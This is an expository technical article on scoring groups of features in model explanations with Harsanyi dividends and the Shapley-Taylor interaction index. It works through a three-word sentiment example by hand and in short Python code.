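# Harsanyi dividends and the Shapley-Taylor interaction index: scoring groups of features and the cost of exponentially many subsets

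## Features as players, and what single-feature scores leave out

Harsanyi dividends and the Shapley-Taylor interaction index explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring groups of its inputs as well as single inputs. Both come from cooperative game theory, which studies how much a group of players can earn together and how the players might share the earnings. Harsanyi dividends split the output exactly into one term for every possible group of inputs. A model with n inputs has 2^n such groups, counting the empty one, so the number of terms doubles with each added input. The Shapley-Taylor index compresses these terms into scores for groups up to a size that the user picks.

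The more familiar kind of explanation gives each input one score and doesn't score groups. Its standard version is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a rule for dividing the proceeds of a game. Group scores build on the Shapley value and recover some of the information it loses by averaging.

### Turning a prediction into a game

A feature is one unit of the input that can be kept or removed, such as a word in a sentence, a patch of an image or a column in a table. The features are the players in a game. The set of all n features is *N*, and any subset S of it is a coalition. The value function v gives each coalition a payoff v(S), the model's output when only the features in S remain. The ordinary prediction is v(*N*), and v(∅) is the output with every feature removed.

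*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that a machine-learning model is not a coalitional game by default, so anyone who wants to explain it must first build the game by defining such a function. Removing features is the difficult part, because a network that takes thirteen numbers cannot run on nine. Each removed feature needs a substitute value. Filling it in is called masking, and the substitute value is called the baseline.

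Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 existing explanation methods that work by removing features, in many different ways. Some set the missing features to zero. Some use a default, such as grey for the pixels of an image, and at least one uses a generative model to fill in plausible content. Others average the model's output over replacement values from the data. For example, if a model predicts medical costs and the "smoker" column is removed for a customer aged sixty, the replacement values can come from all customers or only from customers of about that age. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two averages agree only when the features are statistically independent, which columns in real tables rarely are.

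None of these masking rules is the correct one. The rule is part of the definition of v, so two analysts who mask differently are explaining two different games, and a new baseline can change the scores even when the model and its prediction stay the same. The one formal condition is that v(S) may depend only on the features in S. Blurring, a popular way to "remove" parts of an image, fails this condition because a large object such as a mountain is still visible afterward, as Covert and colleagues point out.

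### A three-word example

Suppose a model scores the sentiment of short phrases, with positive numbers for praise and negative numbers for complaint, and its input is "absolutely not good". The features are the three words "absolutely" (A), "not" (N) and "good" (G). Plain N always means the word "not", while italic *N* is the set of all features, here ANG. Masking each combination of words gives eight outputs, whose values are invented and kept small to make the arithmetic easy.

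| Words kept | Coalition S | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | ∅ | 0 |
| absolutely | A | 0 |
| not | N | −1 |
| good | G | 4 |
| absolutely, not | AN | −1 |
| absolutely, good | AG | 6 |
| not, good | NG | −3 |
| absolutely, not, good | ANG | −4 |

The model's scores are sensible. It scores "good" at 4 and "absolutely good" at 6. Adding "not" to "good" makes the sentiment negative, and adding "absolutely" as well makes it slightly more negative.

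### The Shapley value

The full phrase scores −4, and the task is to divide that score among its three words. An obvious approach is to start with no words, add them back one at a time, and credit each word with the change it causes. That change, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), is the marginal contribution of feature i to the coalition S already in place. It depends on the order in which the words are added. "Good" raises the score by 6 when only "absolutely" is in place, but lowers it by 3 when added last, because "not" is then already present.

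Shapley's solution was to try every order and take the average. Three words have six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | N adds | G adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, N, G | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| A, G, N | 0 | −10 | 6 |
| N, A, G | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| N, G, A | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| G, A, N | 2 | −10 | 4 |
| G, N, A | −1 | −7 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | −5 | 1 |

So the Shapley values are 0 for "absolutely", −5 for "not" and 1 for "good". Several orders can put the same coalition in front of a feature, so it is possible to group them and sum over coalitions instead:

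φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ *N* ∖ {i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For "absolutely", no word comes before it in two of the six orders, only "not" does in one, only "good" in one, and both words in two.

Averaging over orders may look like one arbitrary choice among many. The main argument for it is that it is the only rule with four properties, or axioms:

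- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(*N*) − v(∅). In the example, 0 − 5 + 1 = −4.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition without them get the same score.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. A model that averages two networks gets the average of their scores, provided the masking is the same.
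- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output, whatever else is present, scores zero.

Shapley's own list had three axioms, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* records, because the original efficiency axiom already covered the dummy players. The uniqueness proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline for games with v(∅) = 0, is short. Any such game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, meaning games that pay 1 when every member of some fixed set is present and 0 otherwise. In a unanimity game the dummy axiom gives outsiders nothing, while symmetry and efficiency force equal shares on the members. Linearity then settles the scores for the whole sum. (The weights in that sum are the Harsanyi dividends.)

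The idea of explaining single predictions this way is older than its current fame, but it became standard after Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They treated an explanation as a small model in its own right, of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They proved that, within this form, only the Shapley values satisfy three requirements: the explanation must match the prediction, absent features must score nothing, and a feature's score must not fall when its contributions rise or stay the same. The proof is fine. The restriction sits in the form of g, which has a term for each feature and no term for two features together.

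### What the zero hides

"Absolutely" has a score of 0, even though it adds 2 to "good" and takes 1 away from "not good". The +2 occurs in one order out of six and the −1 in two, so they cancel. A reader who sees only the scores would reasonably conclude that the word has no effect. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this mistake, because it only guarantees that a feature with no effect scores zero, and features with substantial effects can also score zero.

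The other two scores are also odd. "Good" is worth 4 by itself, yet its score is 1, because the average mixes its value as praise with its value when "not" is there to negate it. A model with no interactions would get the same three scores if "good" were always worth 1, "not" were always worth −5, and "absolutely" were always worth 0. That model agrees with the table on the full phrase and on the empty one, but it gives "absolutely good" a 1 where the table has a 6. Nobody could tell the two models apart from the Shapley values alone, because they reduce seven numbers to three.

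In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) found word pairs with large interactions in a real model, a neural network that rates movie reviews. One review began "A crisp psychological drama". The word "A" had almost no effect of its own, but its interaction with "crisp" accounted for 0.48 of the total change in the model's output. They interpret this to mean that "crisp" counts for more at the very start of a review, which "A" marks. In another review, where the reviewer promised that fans "won't be disappointed", the negation appeared as a word-pair interaction that accounted for 0.778 of the total change.

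*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) roughly estimates how often features with similar scores behave differently in tabular data. It compares a feature's effect when the other columns are filled from background data with its effect when they hold their actual values. Each entry, meaning one feature in one prediction, is then labelled by whether the context leaves the feature's effect unchanged, amplifies it, makes it redundant, switches it off ("gated") or reverses it. Among pairs of entries whose SHAP values had the same sign and were within 10% of each other, between 45% and 57% had different labels, depending on the dataset. In two predictions of wine quality, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but it acted independently of the other measurements in one prediction, while they amplified its effect in the other.

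The exact percentages deserve some caution because the labels depend on a threshold for the smallest effect worth counting, and Oh kept only the 812 of 3,360 labels that were confident and active. Still, the share was 36% even when both entries concerned the same feature, so comparing unlike columns does not fully explain it.

Oh's medical-insurance model has an interaction similar to the one with "absolutely". Smoking by itself raises the predicted cost a great deal. For smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, the interaction with the rest of the record added about $7,200 on average to the effect of smoking. For smokers below 30, it reduced the effect by about $8,800. The group above 30 had only seven people in it, and these figures describe a fitted model, not what causes medical bills. But a single score for "smoker" would hide the interaction's change of sign at the usual cutoff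 for obesity.

### Measuring a joint effect

To score "absolutely" and "good" as a pair, one needs a quantity that leaves out what each word does without the other. The discrete derivative does this. For two features i and j, added to a coalition T that contains neither,

δᵢⱼ v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is the effect of adding i when j is present, minus the effect of adding i when j is absent. If the two features do not interact in the presence of T, the effects are equal and the result is zero. For "absolutely" and "good" with nothing else in place, the table gives

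δ_AG v(∅) = v(AG) − v(A) − v(G) + v(∅) = 6 − 0 − 4 + 0 = 2

With "not" already present, the same pair gives −4 − (−1) − (−3) + (−1) = −1. So the joint effect of two features has the same weakness as the effect of one, because it also depends on which other features are present.

People often call a positive value synergy and a negative one redundancy. These names are useful but imprecise. In "absolutely not good", the −1 comes from "absolutely" strengthening the negation, not from redundancy between "absolutely" and "good".

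For a set S of any size, the definition alternates signs over all the subsets W of S:

δ_S v(T) = Σ over W ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |W|) × v(T ∪ W)

where T again shares no members with S. With one feature in S this is the marginal contribution, and with two it is the formula above. With three, the full triple counts positively, its pairs negatively, its single members positively, and T by itself negatively. Each derivative is also a difference of smaller ones. The derivative for three words measures how far the joint effect of two of them shifts when the third arrives, which is the shift from 2 to −1 just computed.

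### What an interaction index has to deliver

A model with twenty features has 190 pairs, and each pair has a derivative for every one of the 2^18 = 262,144 coalitions T it can join, which is far too many for anyone to read. An interaction index combines the derivatives for each non-empty subset of up to k features into one score, where k is called the order of explanation. With k = 2, twenty features get 20 single-feature scores and 190 pair scores. With k = 1, there are only single-feature scores, and the Shapley-Taylor index becomes the Shapley value.

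The single scores have to stay in the explanation because a pair score can be ambiguous without them. Oh demonstrates this with two inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and masking by averaging. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either input is above 0.5, and both are. Each input then makes the other unnecessary. Now suppose a model outputs 1 only if both inputs are above 0.5, and just the first one is. The low second input then stops the first from having an effect. These situations are opposite, but the pair score is −0.25 in both. The single scores distinguish them, since both inputs raise the output by 0.25 in the first case, while in the second case the first input raises it by 0.25 and the second lowers it by the same amount.

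The Shapley axioms carry over to groups with small changes. Linearity and symmetry are essentially unchanged. Dhamdhere and colleagues state the dummy axiom for any feature that contributes the same amount to every coalition. Such a feature keeps that amount as its own score, and every larger group that contains it scores zero. Efficiency now requires the scores of all the scored subsets to add up to v(*N*) − v(∅). For "absolutely not good" with k = 2, the three word scores and three pair scores must add up to −4.

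*Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that the four axioms determine a unique rule only when k = 1. When k is 2 or more, they don't specify how to divide the joint effect of more than k features among the smaller groups that receive scores. In the example, "not", "absolutely" and "good" all interact, but at k = 2 only single words and pairs can receive a score, so the axioms leave open how to divide the three-word effect.

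## Computing Harsanyi dividends

The Harsanyi dividend m(S) is the part of the output that appears only when all of coalition S is present and that no smaller subset accounts for. For "absolutely not good", it gives the size of the three-word effect, which we need to know before we can divide that effect.

### Dividends as payments

The economist John Harsanyi introduced dividends in 1959 in a theory of how people bargain over a joint gain. Besner (2022), in *The grand dividends value*, describes the central assumption that each player belongs simultaneously to every coalition, or "syndicate", that could include that player. Each syndicate guarantees a payment, the dividend, which its members divide among themselves and receive in addition to anything from their other syndicates. A dividend can be negative, in which case the members share a loss.

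Harsanyi (1963), in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, extended the theory to games where players cannot freely transfer their gains to one another. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, gives the condition that defines the solution. After weights put the players' payoffs on a common scale, each member of a coalition receives the sum of the dividends from every subcoalition it belongs to, and each subcoalition gives all its members the same dividend. A model's output is easier to handle because it is a single number that can be divided like money. The interpretation of coalitions as syndicates means little when the players are words, but the dividends can be computed for any value function.

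### Working them out by hand

The calculation starts with the smallest coalitions and works upward. The dividend of the empty set is v(∅), which is 0 in the example. For every other coalition, subtract the dividends of all its smaller subsets from its output:

m(S) = v(S) − Σ over T ⊊ S of m(T)

| Coalition S | v(S) minus the smaller dividends | m(S) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| N | −1 | −1 |
| G | 4 | 4 |
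| AN | −1 − (0 − 1) | 0 |
| AG | 6 − (0 + 4) | 2 |
| NG | −3 − (−1 + 4) | −6 |
| ANG | −4 − (0 − 1 + 4 + 0 + 2 − 6) | −3 |

The seven dividends add up to −4, the score of the full phrase. The separate effects of "not" and "good" add up to 3, but the pair scores −3, so its dividend is −6. The dividends of the single words and pairs add up to −1, so the three-word dividend is −3.

A and AN both have a dividend of zero because "absolutely" changes nothing in this model unless "good" is also there. Dehez (2015) reports a lemma that covers such cases in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*: if player j contributes nothing without player i, then every coalition that contains j but not i has a dividend of zero.

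There is also a closed form, which goes straight from the outputs to any one dividend:

m(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

This is the discrete derivative of S, taken when no other feature is present. For the whole phrase it gives

m(ANG) = v(ANG) − v(AN) − v(AG) − v(NG) + v(A) + v(N) + v(G) − v(∅) = −4 + 1 − 6 + 3 + 0 − 1 + 4 − 0 = −3

which is also the shift from 2 to −1 in the joint effect of "absolutely" and "good" when "not" arrives.

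The closed form agrees with the recursion because the closed-form dividends of all subsets S of a coalition U add up to v(U), as the recursion requires. In this sum, each v(T) appears once for every S between T and U, with a sign that alternates with the size of S. If T is smaller than U, half of these signs are plus and half are minus, so v(T) cancels and only v(U) is left.

A real model rarely outputs 0 when every feature is masked. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the example of a model with two features that outputs α with neither present, β and γ with each one alone, and δ with both. The dividends are α for the empty set, β − α and γ − α for the single features, and δ − β − γ + α for the pair. The empty set's dividend is a constant term, like the intercept in a regression. An analyst can keep it or remove it by first subtracting v(∅) from every output, and the other dividends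 are the same either way.

### Why there is only one answer

Two analysts with the same table of outputs will always get the same dividends. The proof again uses unanimity games, with u_T standing for the one that pays 1 when all of T is present. Shapley's 1953 paper, now online as *A value for n-person games* (2009), set out to put a value on the prospect of having to play a game. Dehez credits Shapley with showing that the unanimity games form a basis, meaning that every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way:

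v = Σ over non-empty T ⊆ *N* of m(T) × u_T

At "absolutely good", for example, only the games for A, G and AG are nonzero, and their weights of 0, 4 and 2 sum to 6. The proof that these weights are unique takes four steps.

1. A game with v(∅) = 0 is a list of 2^n − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty coalition. There are also 2^n − 1 unanimity games. With three words, both counts are seven.
2. Suppose that some weights α_T, not all zero, made the sum of α_T × u_T equal to zero at every coalition. Among the sets with a non-zero weight, pick a smallest one and call it R.
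3. Evaluate the sum at R. A game u_T pays out there only if T is inside R, and every set strictly inside R has weight zero. The sum at R is therefore just α_R. It has to be zero, which contradicts the choice of R. So the unanimity games are independent: only all-zero weights produce the zero game.
4. In a space of 2^n − 1 dimensions, 2^n − 1 independent games form a basis, so every game has a set of weights. If it had two different sets, subtracting one from the other would give non-zero weights for the zero game, which step 3 rules out.

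*Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) describes the dividends as the coordinates of a game in the basis of unanimity games. The proof shows that the dividends are uniquely determined once the analyst has chosen v and this basis. Another basis would give the same game different coordinates, just as redrawing the axes on a map changes the coordinates of a place. The proof gives no reason to prefer unanimity games to another basis.

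Dividends give a convenient way to describe how complicated a game is. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* calls a game k-additive if the dividends of all groups larger than k are zero. A 1-additive game has no interactions. With twenty features, a 2-additive game needs 210 numbers, compared with 1,048,575 for an unrestricted game.

### Equal shares give the Shapley value

Harsanyi's other result concerned the division of the payments. If the members of each coalition split its dividend equally, every player ends up with the Shapley value:

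φᵢ = Σ over S containing i of m(S) / |S|

As features arrive one at a time, the term m(S)u_S adds m(S) to the output when the last member of S arrives, because u_S then goes from 0 to 1. The Shapley value credits this change to the arriving feature. Over all orders, each member of S is equally often the last of S to arrive, so each gets an equal share of m(S).

For the three words, this gives

- "absolutely": 0 + 0/2 + 2/2 − 3/3 = 0
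- "not": −1 + 0/2 − 6/2 − 3/3 = −5
- "good": 4 + 2/2 − 6/2 − 3/3 = 1

These values match the averages over the six orders, and the dividends explain the misleading zero for "absolutely". The word gets +1 as its half of the dividend with "good" and −1 as its third of the three-word dividend. The dividends also show that the word does contribute. As Dehez notes, a player contributes nothing to any coalition if and only if every coalition containing that player has a dividend of zero, and "absolutely" belongs to two coalitions with nonzero dividends.

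Dividing the dividends equally is a separate choice, made after they are computed. Dehez surveys the alternatives, including the weighted version that Shapley considered in 1953 for players who are alike in the game but differ in some other way. Besner objects to the assumption that a coalition and its parts can all produce value at the same time. In his example, three firms pool patents, and a larger partnership stops the smaller ones from operating. The Shapley value gives the third firm 9 of the total of 18. That firm would refuse, because it could earn 11 from two separate partnerships. Besner's own rule gives it 11⅓. The objection doesn't carry over directly to a masked network, which has no firms that could refuse their share. But it shows that equal sharing needs its own justification, because the uniqueness of the dividends doesn't provide one.

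### Reading a dividend as an AND

Write xᵢ = 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is masked. The product of the x's in a set S is then 1 only when all of S is present, so it is the unanimity game u_S in another notation. With a constant term for the empty set, the whole game becomes a polynomial:

v(x) = Σ over S ⊆ *N* of m(S) × Π over i ∈ S of xᵢ

Each product is a logical AND, and Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, interpret m(S) as the strength of an AND pattern that the model has learned. Their example is the sentence "sit down and take it easy", in which "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down". Masking any one of the three words removes the effect.

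Harsanyi dividends reproduce a network's output on all 2^n masked versions of an input, but this doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the network's logic, because the same theorem holds for every value function. Even a table of random numbers has dividends that reproduce it exactly, so this isn't evidence that a network computes ANDs. The finding that trained networks have only a few large dividends is better evidence, since a random table would have many.

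Even a correct dividend is easy to misread, because it corrects for the smaller dividends inside it. The phrase "absolutely not good" has a sentiment of −4, but its dividend is −3. Of that, −2 cancels the +2 that "absolutely" adds to "good", which no longer applies once "not" is present, and the other −1 is for the stronger negation.

The problem gets worse when one feature can stand in for another. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, consider the review "This movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to signal a complaint. Suppose a model outputs −1 if the review contains at least one of them and 0 otherwise. Then each adjective has a dividend of −1, and the pair has a dividend of −1 + 1 + 1 = +1. This +1 only corrects for counting the complaint twice, but someone who reads it as a learned pattern would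 conclude that the model scores the combination as positive.

With more features the corrections need corrections. An OR of n features outputs 1 if any of them is present, and as a polynomial it is

1 − Π over i ∈ *N* of (1 − xᵢ)

Multiplying out the product gives every non-empty subset a dividend of +1 if its size is odd and −1 if its size is even. A rule that can be stated in one short sentence therefore has 2^n − 1 non-zero dividends. With twenty features, there are 1,048,575 dividends, all equal in magnitude, so there is no sound basis for calling some more important than others.

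Zheng and colleagues allow OR terms alongside the AND terms, a remedy they credit to Li and Zhang. An OR term for S is active when at least one member of S is present. The analyst splits every masked output into two parts, describes one with ANDs and the other with ORs, and adjusts the split to minimize the sum of the terms' absolute values. The two adjectives then need only one OR term of −1. However, the explanation is no longer unique. Every possible split reproduces the outputs exactly, so the analyst chooses between them based on a preference for short explanations.

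### The same output in parity functions

Another basis comes from computer science. The parity function of a set S is +1 when an even number of its members are present and −1 when an odd number are:

χ_S(T) = (−1)^(|S ∩ T|)

Any value function is a weighted sum of parity functions. The weights are its Fourier coefficients, and Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, give the formula:

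v̂(S) = (1/2^n) × Σ over T ⊆ *N* of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) × v(T)

Some rules are much shorter when written in parity functions than in dividends. For example, a model that outputs 1 if an odd number of its features are present and 0 otherwise can be written as ½ − ½χ_*N*, which has a constant and one other term. In dividends, every non-empty S has m(S) = (−2)^(|S| − 1), so single features have 1, pairs have −2 and triples have 4. If the model has twenty features and all are present, the full set's dividend is −524,288, and the other dividends cancel it to give an output of 0.

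The comparison comes out the other way for an AND. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, point out that an AND of d features, which has one dividend, needs all 2^d possible Fourier coefficients on those features. Grabisch and Labreuche give formulas for converting in both directions:

v̂(S) = (−1)^|S| × Σ over T ⊇ S of m(T) / 2^|T|

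m(S) = (−2)^|S| × Σ over T ⊇ S of v̂(T)

Both sums run over the sets that contain S, so one large set affects all its subsets. A single Fourier term on five features can therefore turn into as many as 32 dividends. This matters for methods that find a few Fourier terms and then convert them, such as *ProxySPEX* (2025), which explains the outputs of language models.

The table below describes "absolutely not good" in all three ways. The OR weights use OR terms alone, with no AND terms mixed in.

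| Subset | Dividend (AND) | OR weight | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| A | 0 | −1 | −0.125 |
| N | −1 | −10 | 2.375 |
| G | 4 | −3 | −0.625 |
| AN | 0 | 3 | −0.375 |
| AG | 2 | 1 | 0.125 |
| NG | −6 | 9 | −1.875 |
| ANG | −3 | −3 | 0.375 |

Each column reproduces all eight outputs exactly and is unique in its own basis, but "good" gets 4 in one and −3 in another. Dividends measure the effect of adding features to an empty input, where "good" adds 4. OR weights measure the effect of removing features from the full phrase, which scores −4 with "good" and −1 without it, so "good" accounts for −3. The Fourier coefficient averages over all the coalitions. Its sign is reversed for single features because a parity function is −1 when its one feature is present, so −0.625 means that "good" raises the output by 1.25 on average.

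A large coefficient also means different things in the two bases. Grabisch and Labreuche note that the parity functions are orthogonal, while the unanimity games are not. For orthogonal functions, the squared coefficients add up to the mean squared output, which is 9.875 in the example. A large Fourier coefficient therefore matters across the masked outputs as a whole, but a large dividend may not, because unanimity games overlap. Any coalition that switches on AG also switches on A and G, and a neighboring dividend can cancel most of the effect. Erginbas and colleagues add that this overlap prevents standard compressed sensing from working. Compressed sensing is a family of methods for recovering a few large coefficients from a small number of measurements.

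### The fast transform

Both the recursion and the closed form are fast enough for three words, but the repeated work makes them slow for twenty features. The closed form sums 2^|S| terms for each subset S, so computing it for all subsets of n features takes 3^n terms, or about 3.5 billion when n is 20.

A faster method reuses partial results. Kennes and Smets call it the fast Möbius transform in *Computational Aspects of the Möbius Transform* (2013), an online copy of work from the early 1990s. (Mathematicians call the step from outputs to dividends the Möbius transform.) They wanted it for expert systems that combine uncertain evidence, where the slow version had been a major obstacle. *Advances in exact Bayesian structure discovery in Bayesian networks* (2012) gives its running time as proportional to n × 2^n, compared with 3^n for the direct method.

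The procedure updates a table of the outputs for all coalitions, one feature at a time. For feature i, it goes through every coalition that contains i and subtracts from its value the current value of the same coalition without i. After a pass for each feature, the table contains the dividends.

| Coalition | Output | After A | After N | After G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
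| N | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| G | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AN | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AG | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NG | −3 | −3 | −7 | −6 |
| ANG | −4 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

Half of the coalitions contain any given feature, so each pass takes 2^(n − 1) subtractions and the n passes together take n × 2^(n − 1). That is 12 subtractions for three words and about 10.5 million for twenty features, which an ordinary computer handles easily.

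A program can number the coalitions in binary, with one digit for each feature. Here A counts 1, N counts 2 and G counts 4, so "absolutely good" is coalition 5:

```python
n = 3
v = [0, 0, -1, -1, 4, 6, -3, -4]

m = v.copy()
for i in range(n):
    for S in range(2**n):
        if S & (1 << i):              # S contains feature i
            m[S] -= m[S ^ (1 << i)]   # subtract S without i

print(m)   # [0, 0, -1, 0, 4, 2, -6, -3]
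```

Changing the minus sign in the inner line to a plus turns dividends back into outputs, which is a useful way to check for mistakes. The count of subtractions does not include the work of getting all 2^n outputs, which takes far more computation than the subtractions when the model is large.

### Errors in the outputs

Masked outputs often contain some random error, for instance when the analyst fills in missing features with a random sample of rows from the data. The error grows on its way into the dividends. Suppose that each output has an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². The closed form for m(S) adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs, and the variances of independent errors add up whether the sign is plus or minus. The dividend therefore has variance

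Var m(S) = 2^|S| × σ²

*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) and *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) both prove this. The second paper also shows that the error in the dividend still averages zero. However, any one estimate of a large coalition's dividend can be far off.

If each output in the three-word example had a standard error of 0.1, the three-word dividend would have a standard error of about 0.28, which is small compared with −3. The same error per output would give a standard error of about 3.2 for a ten-feature dividend and about 102 for a twenty-feature one. Averaging repeated measurements would reduce the error, but making a ten-feature dividend as precise as a single raw output would take 1,024 measurements of every output that goes into it.

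The growth in standard error also distorts rankings. In a ten-feature model with no interactions, the full set's true dividend is zero, but its estimate has a standard error of 32σ, compared with about 1.4σ for a single feature. Sorting the estimates by absolute size therefore tends to put large coalitions at the top, and readers may mistake them for complex patterns that the model has learned.

Errors in the outputs are often not independent, which can make the computed dividend more accurate. For any non-empty S, the closed form has as many plus signs as minus signs, so an error that shifts every output by the same amount cancels. Using the same sample of replacement rows for every coalition makes part of the error common to all of them. With a fixed baseline and a deterministic network, repeated runs give the same outputs and there is no sampling error.

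## Computing the Shapley-Taylor interaction index

The full list of dividends is too long to read when a model has many features, and the dividends of the largest subsets are also the noisiest. The Shapley-Taylor index keeps the dividends of subsets below a chosen size unchanged and divides all the others among the subsets of exactly that size.

*A New Interaction Index inspired by the Taylor Series* (Agarwal, 2019) proposed the index for players in cooperative games. A year later, Dhamdhere and colleagues presented it as a way to explain machine-learning models.

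### The procedure

1. Choose the order of explanation k.
2. Score each subset S with fewer than k members by its discrete derivative at the empty set, δ_S v(∅). This is the dividend m(S).
3. For each subset S with exactly k members, put all n features in a random order and find the features that come before every member of S. Compute the discrete derivative of S at that coalition, and average the result over all orders.

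In step 3, a feature that falls between two members of S doesn't count as in place. If the order is A, N, G and the pair is AG, "not" comes after "absolutely", so the pair's joint effect is computed with no other word in place.

For "absolutely not good" at k = 2, step 2 gives the single words scores of 0, −1 and 4. Only one other word can come before each pair. That word is first in two of the six orders, so the pair's joint effect has a weight of ⅓ with that word present and ⅔ without it.

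| Pair | Joint effect with no other word | Joint effect with the third word in place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AN | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| AG | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| NG | −6 | −9 | −7 |

The single words add up to 3 and the pairs to −7, for a total of −4, the score of the full phrase. The total is the same in each order as well as on average. If "absolutely" comes first, for instance, the pairs contribute 0, 2 and −9, which again add up to −7. So the scores have the right total even when an analyst averages over a sample of the orders, a common shortcut when n is large.

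### The closed form

Listing orders is wasteful because many of them put the same coalition in front of S. Let T be a coalition of t features outside S. The features in front of S are exactly T when the members of T fill the first t places and a member of S comes next. There are t! ways to arrange T, k choices for the member of S that follows, and (n − t − 1)! ways to arrange everything after that. Dividing by the n! possible orders gives

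t! × k × (n − t − 1)! / n! = (k/n) / C(n − 1, t)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The score of a subset of size k is therefore

I_S = (k/n) × Σ over T ⊆ *N* ∖ S of δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, |T|)

With n = 3 and k = 2, the weights are ⅔ for the empty set and ⅓ for the one-word coalition, as in the table. With k = 1, the weights are those of the Shapley value.

These weights favor small coalitions. In a random ordering, any other feature has a one-in-three chance of coming before both members of a pair, so in a model with twenty features, on average only six of the other eighteen come before both. A joint effect that appears only when nearly all the other features are present therefore has little influence on the score.

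The single-feature scores at k = 2 depend even more on sparse inputs. They use only v(∅) and the outputs for one feature at a time, so computing all of them for a model with twenty features takes 21 outputs. They therefore describe how the model behaves when almost every feature is masked. Nearly all the computation goes into the pairs, since the closed form for even one pair uses all 2^n outputs.

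### Dividing up the large dividends

The index is easier to understand in terms of dividends. Any game with v(∅) = 0 is the sum of m(T) × u_T over its non-empty coalitions T. The index is linear because it averages discrete derivatives, so we only need to know how it scores a single unanimity game u_T. If v(∅) is not 0, we can first subtract it from every output without changing any score.

For a subset S of size k and one particular order, the derivative is 0 if S has a member outside T, because that member never changes the output of u_T. If S lies inside T, the derivative is 1 when all the other members of T are already in place, because the output then goes from 0 to 1 only when the whole of S arrives. If any of those other members is missing, u_T stays at 0, so the derivative is 0. The score in this order is therefore 1 if S consists of the last k members of T to arrive, and 0 otherwise.

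Every k-member subset of T is equally likely to come last, and there are C(|T|, k) of them. Each therefore gets an equal share, and the scores are

I_S = m(S), if |S| < k

I_S = Σ over T ⊇ S of m(T) / C(|T|, k), if |S| = k

For the three words at k = 2, the only subset with more than two words is the full phrase, whose dividend is −3. This is split equally among the three pairs, so −1 is added to each pair's own dividend. The resulting scores are 0 − 1 = −1 for AN, 2 − 1 = 1 for AG and −6 − 1 = −7 for NG.

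The pair AN has a dividend of 0, so its whole score of −1 is a third of an effect that also needs "good". The two words interact only as part of a larger group, but the score is easy to misread as an effect of the pair alone because it doesn't show which group that is.

Changing k moves these shares around:

| Subset | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N | −5 | −1 | −1 |
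| G | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| AN | no score | −1 | 0 |
| AG | no score | 1 | 2 |
| NG | no score | −7 | −6 |
| ANG | no score | no score | −3 |

The column for k = 1 gives the Shapley value. The column for k = 3 is the full list of dividends, because with k = n the only subset of size k is *N* itself. When k equals a subset's size, the subset's score is its own dividend plus shares of the dividends of larger subsets that contain it. For any larger k, the score is just the subset's own dividend, so it is a mistake to compare a pair score from a k = 2 analysis with one from a k = 3 analysis.

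The columns can also be checked against each other for errors. If each scored subset's score is split equally among its members, each feature's total is its Shapley value for any k. At k = 2, for example, "good" gets 4 + ½ − 3½ = 1. This works because a feature in T belongs to a fraction k/|T| of the k-member subsets of T and gets 1/k of each one's share of T's dividend, which adds up to 1/|T| of the dividend.

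A short program can compute the scores from the dividends, with the coalitions numbered in binary as before:

```python
from math import comb

n, k = 3, 2
m = [0, 0, -1, 0, 4, 2, -6, -3]
size = [bin(S).count("1") for S in range(2**n)]

scores = {}
for S in range(1, 2**n):
    if size[S] < k:
        scores[S] = m[S]
    elif size[S] == k:
        scores[S] = sum(m[T] / comb(size[T], k)
                        for T in range(2**n) if T & S == S)

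print(scores)   # {1: 0, 2: -1, 3: -1.0, 4: 4, 5: 1.0, 6: -7.0}
```

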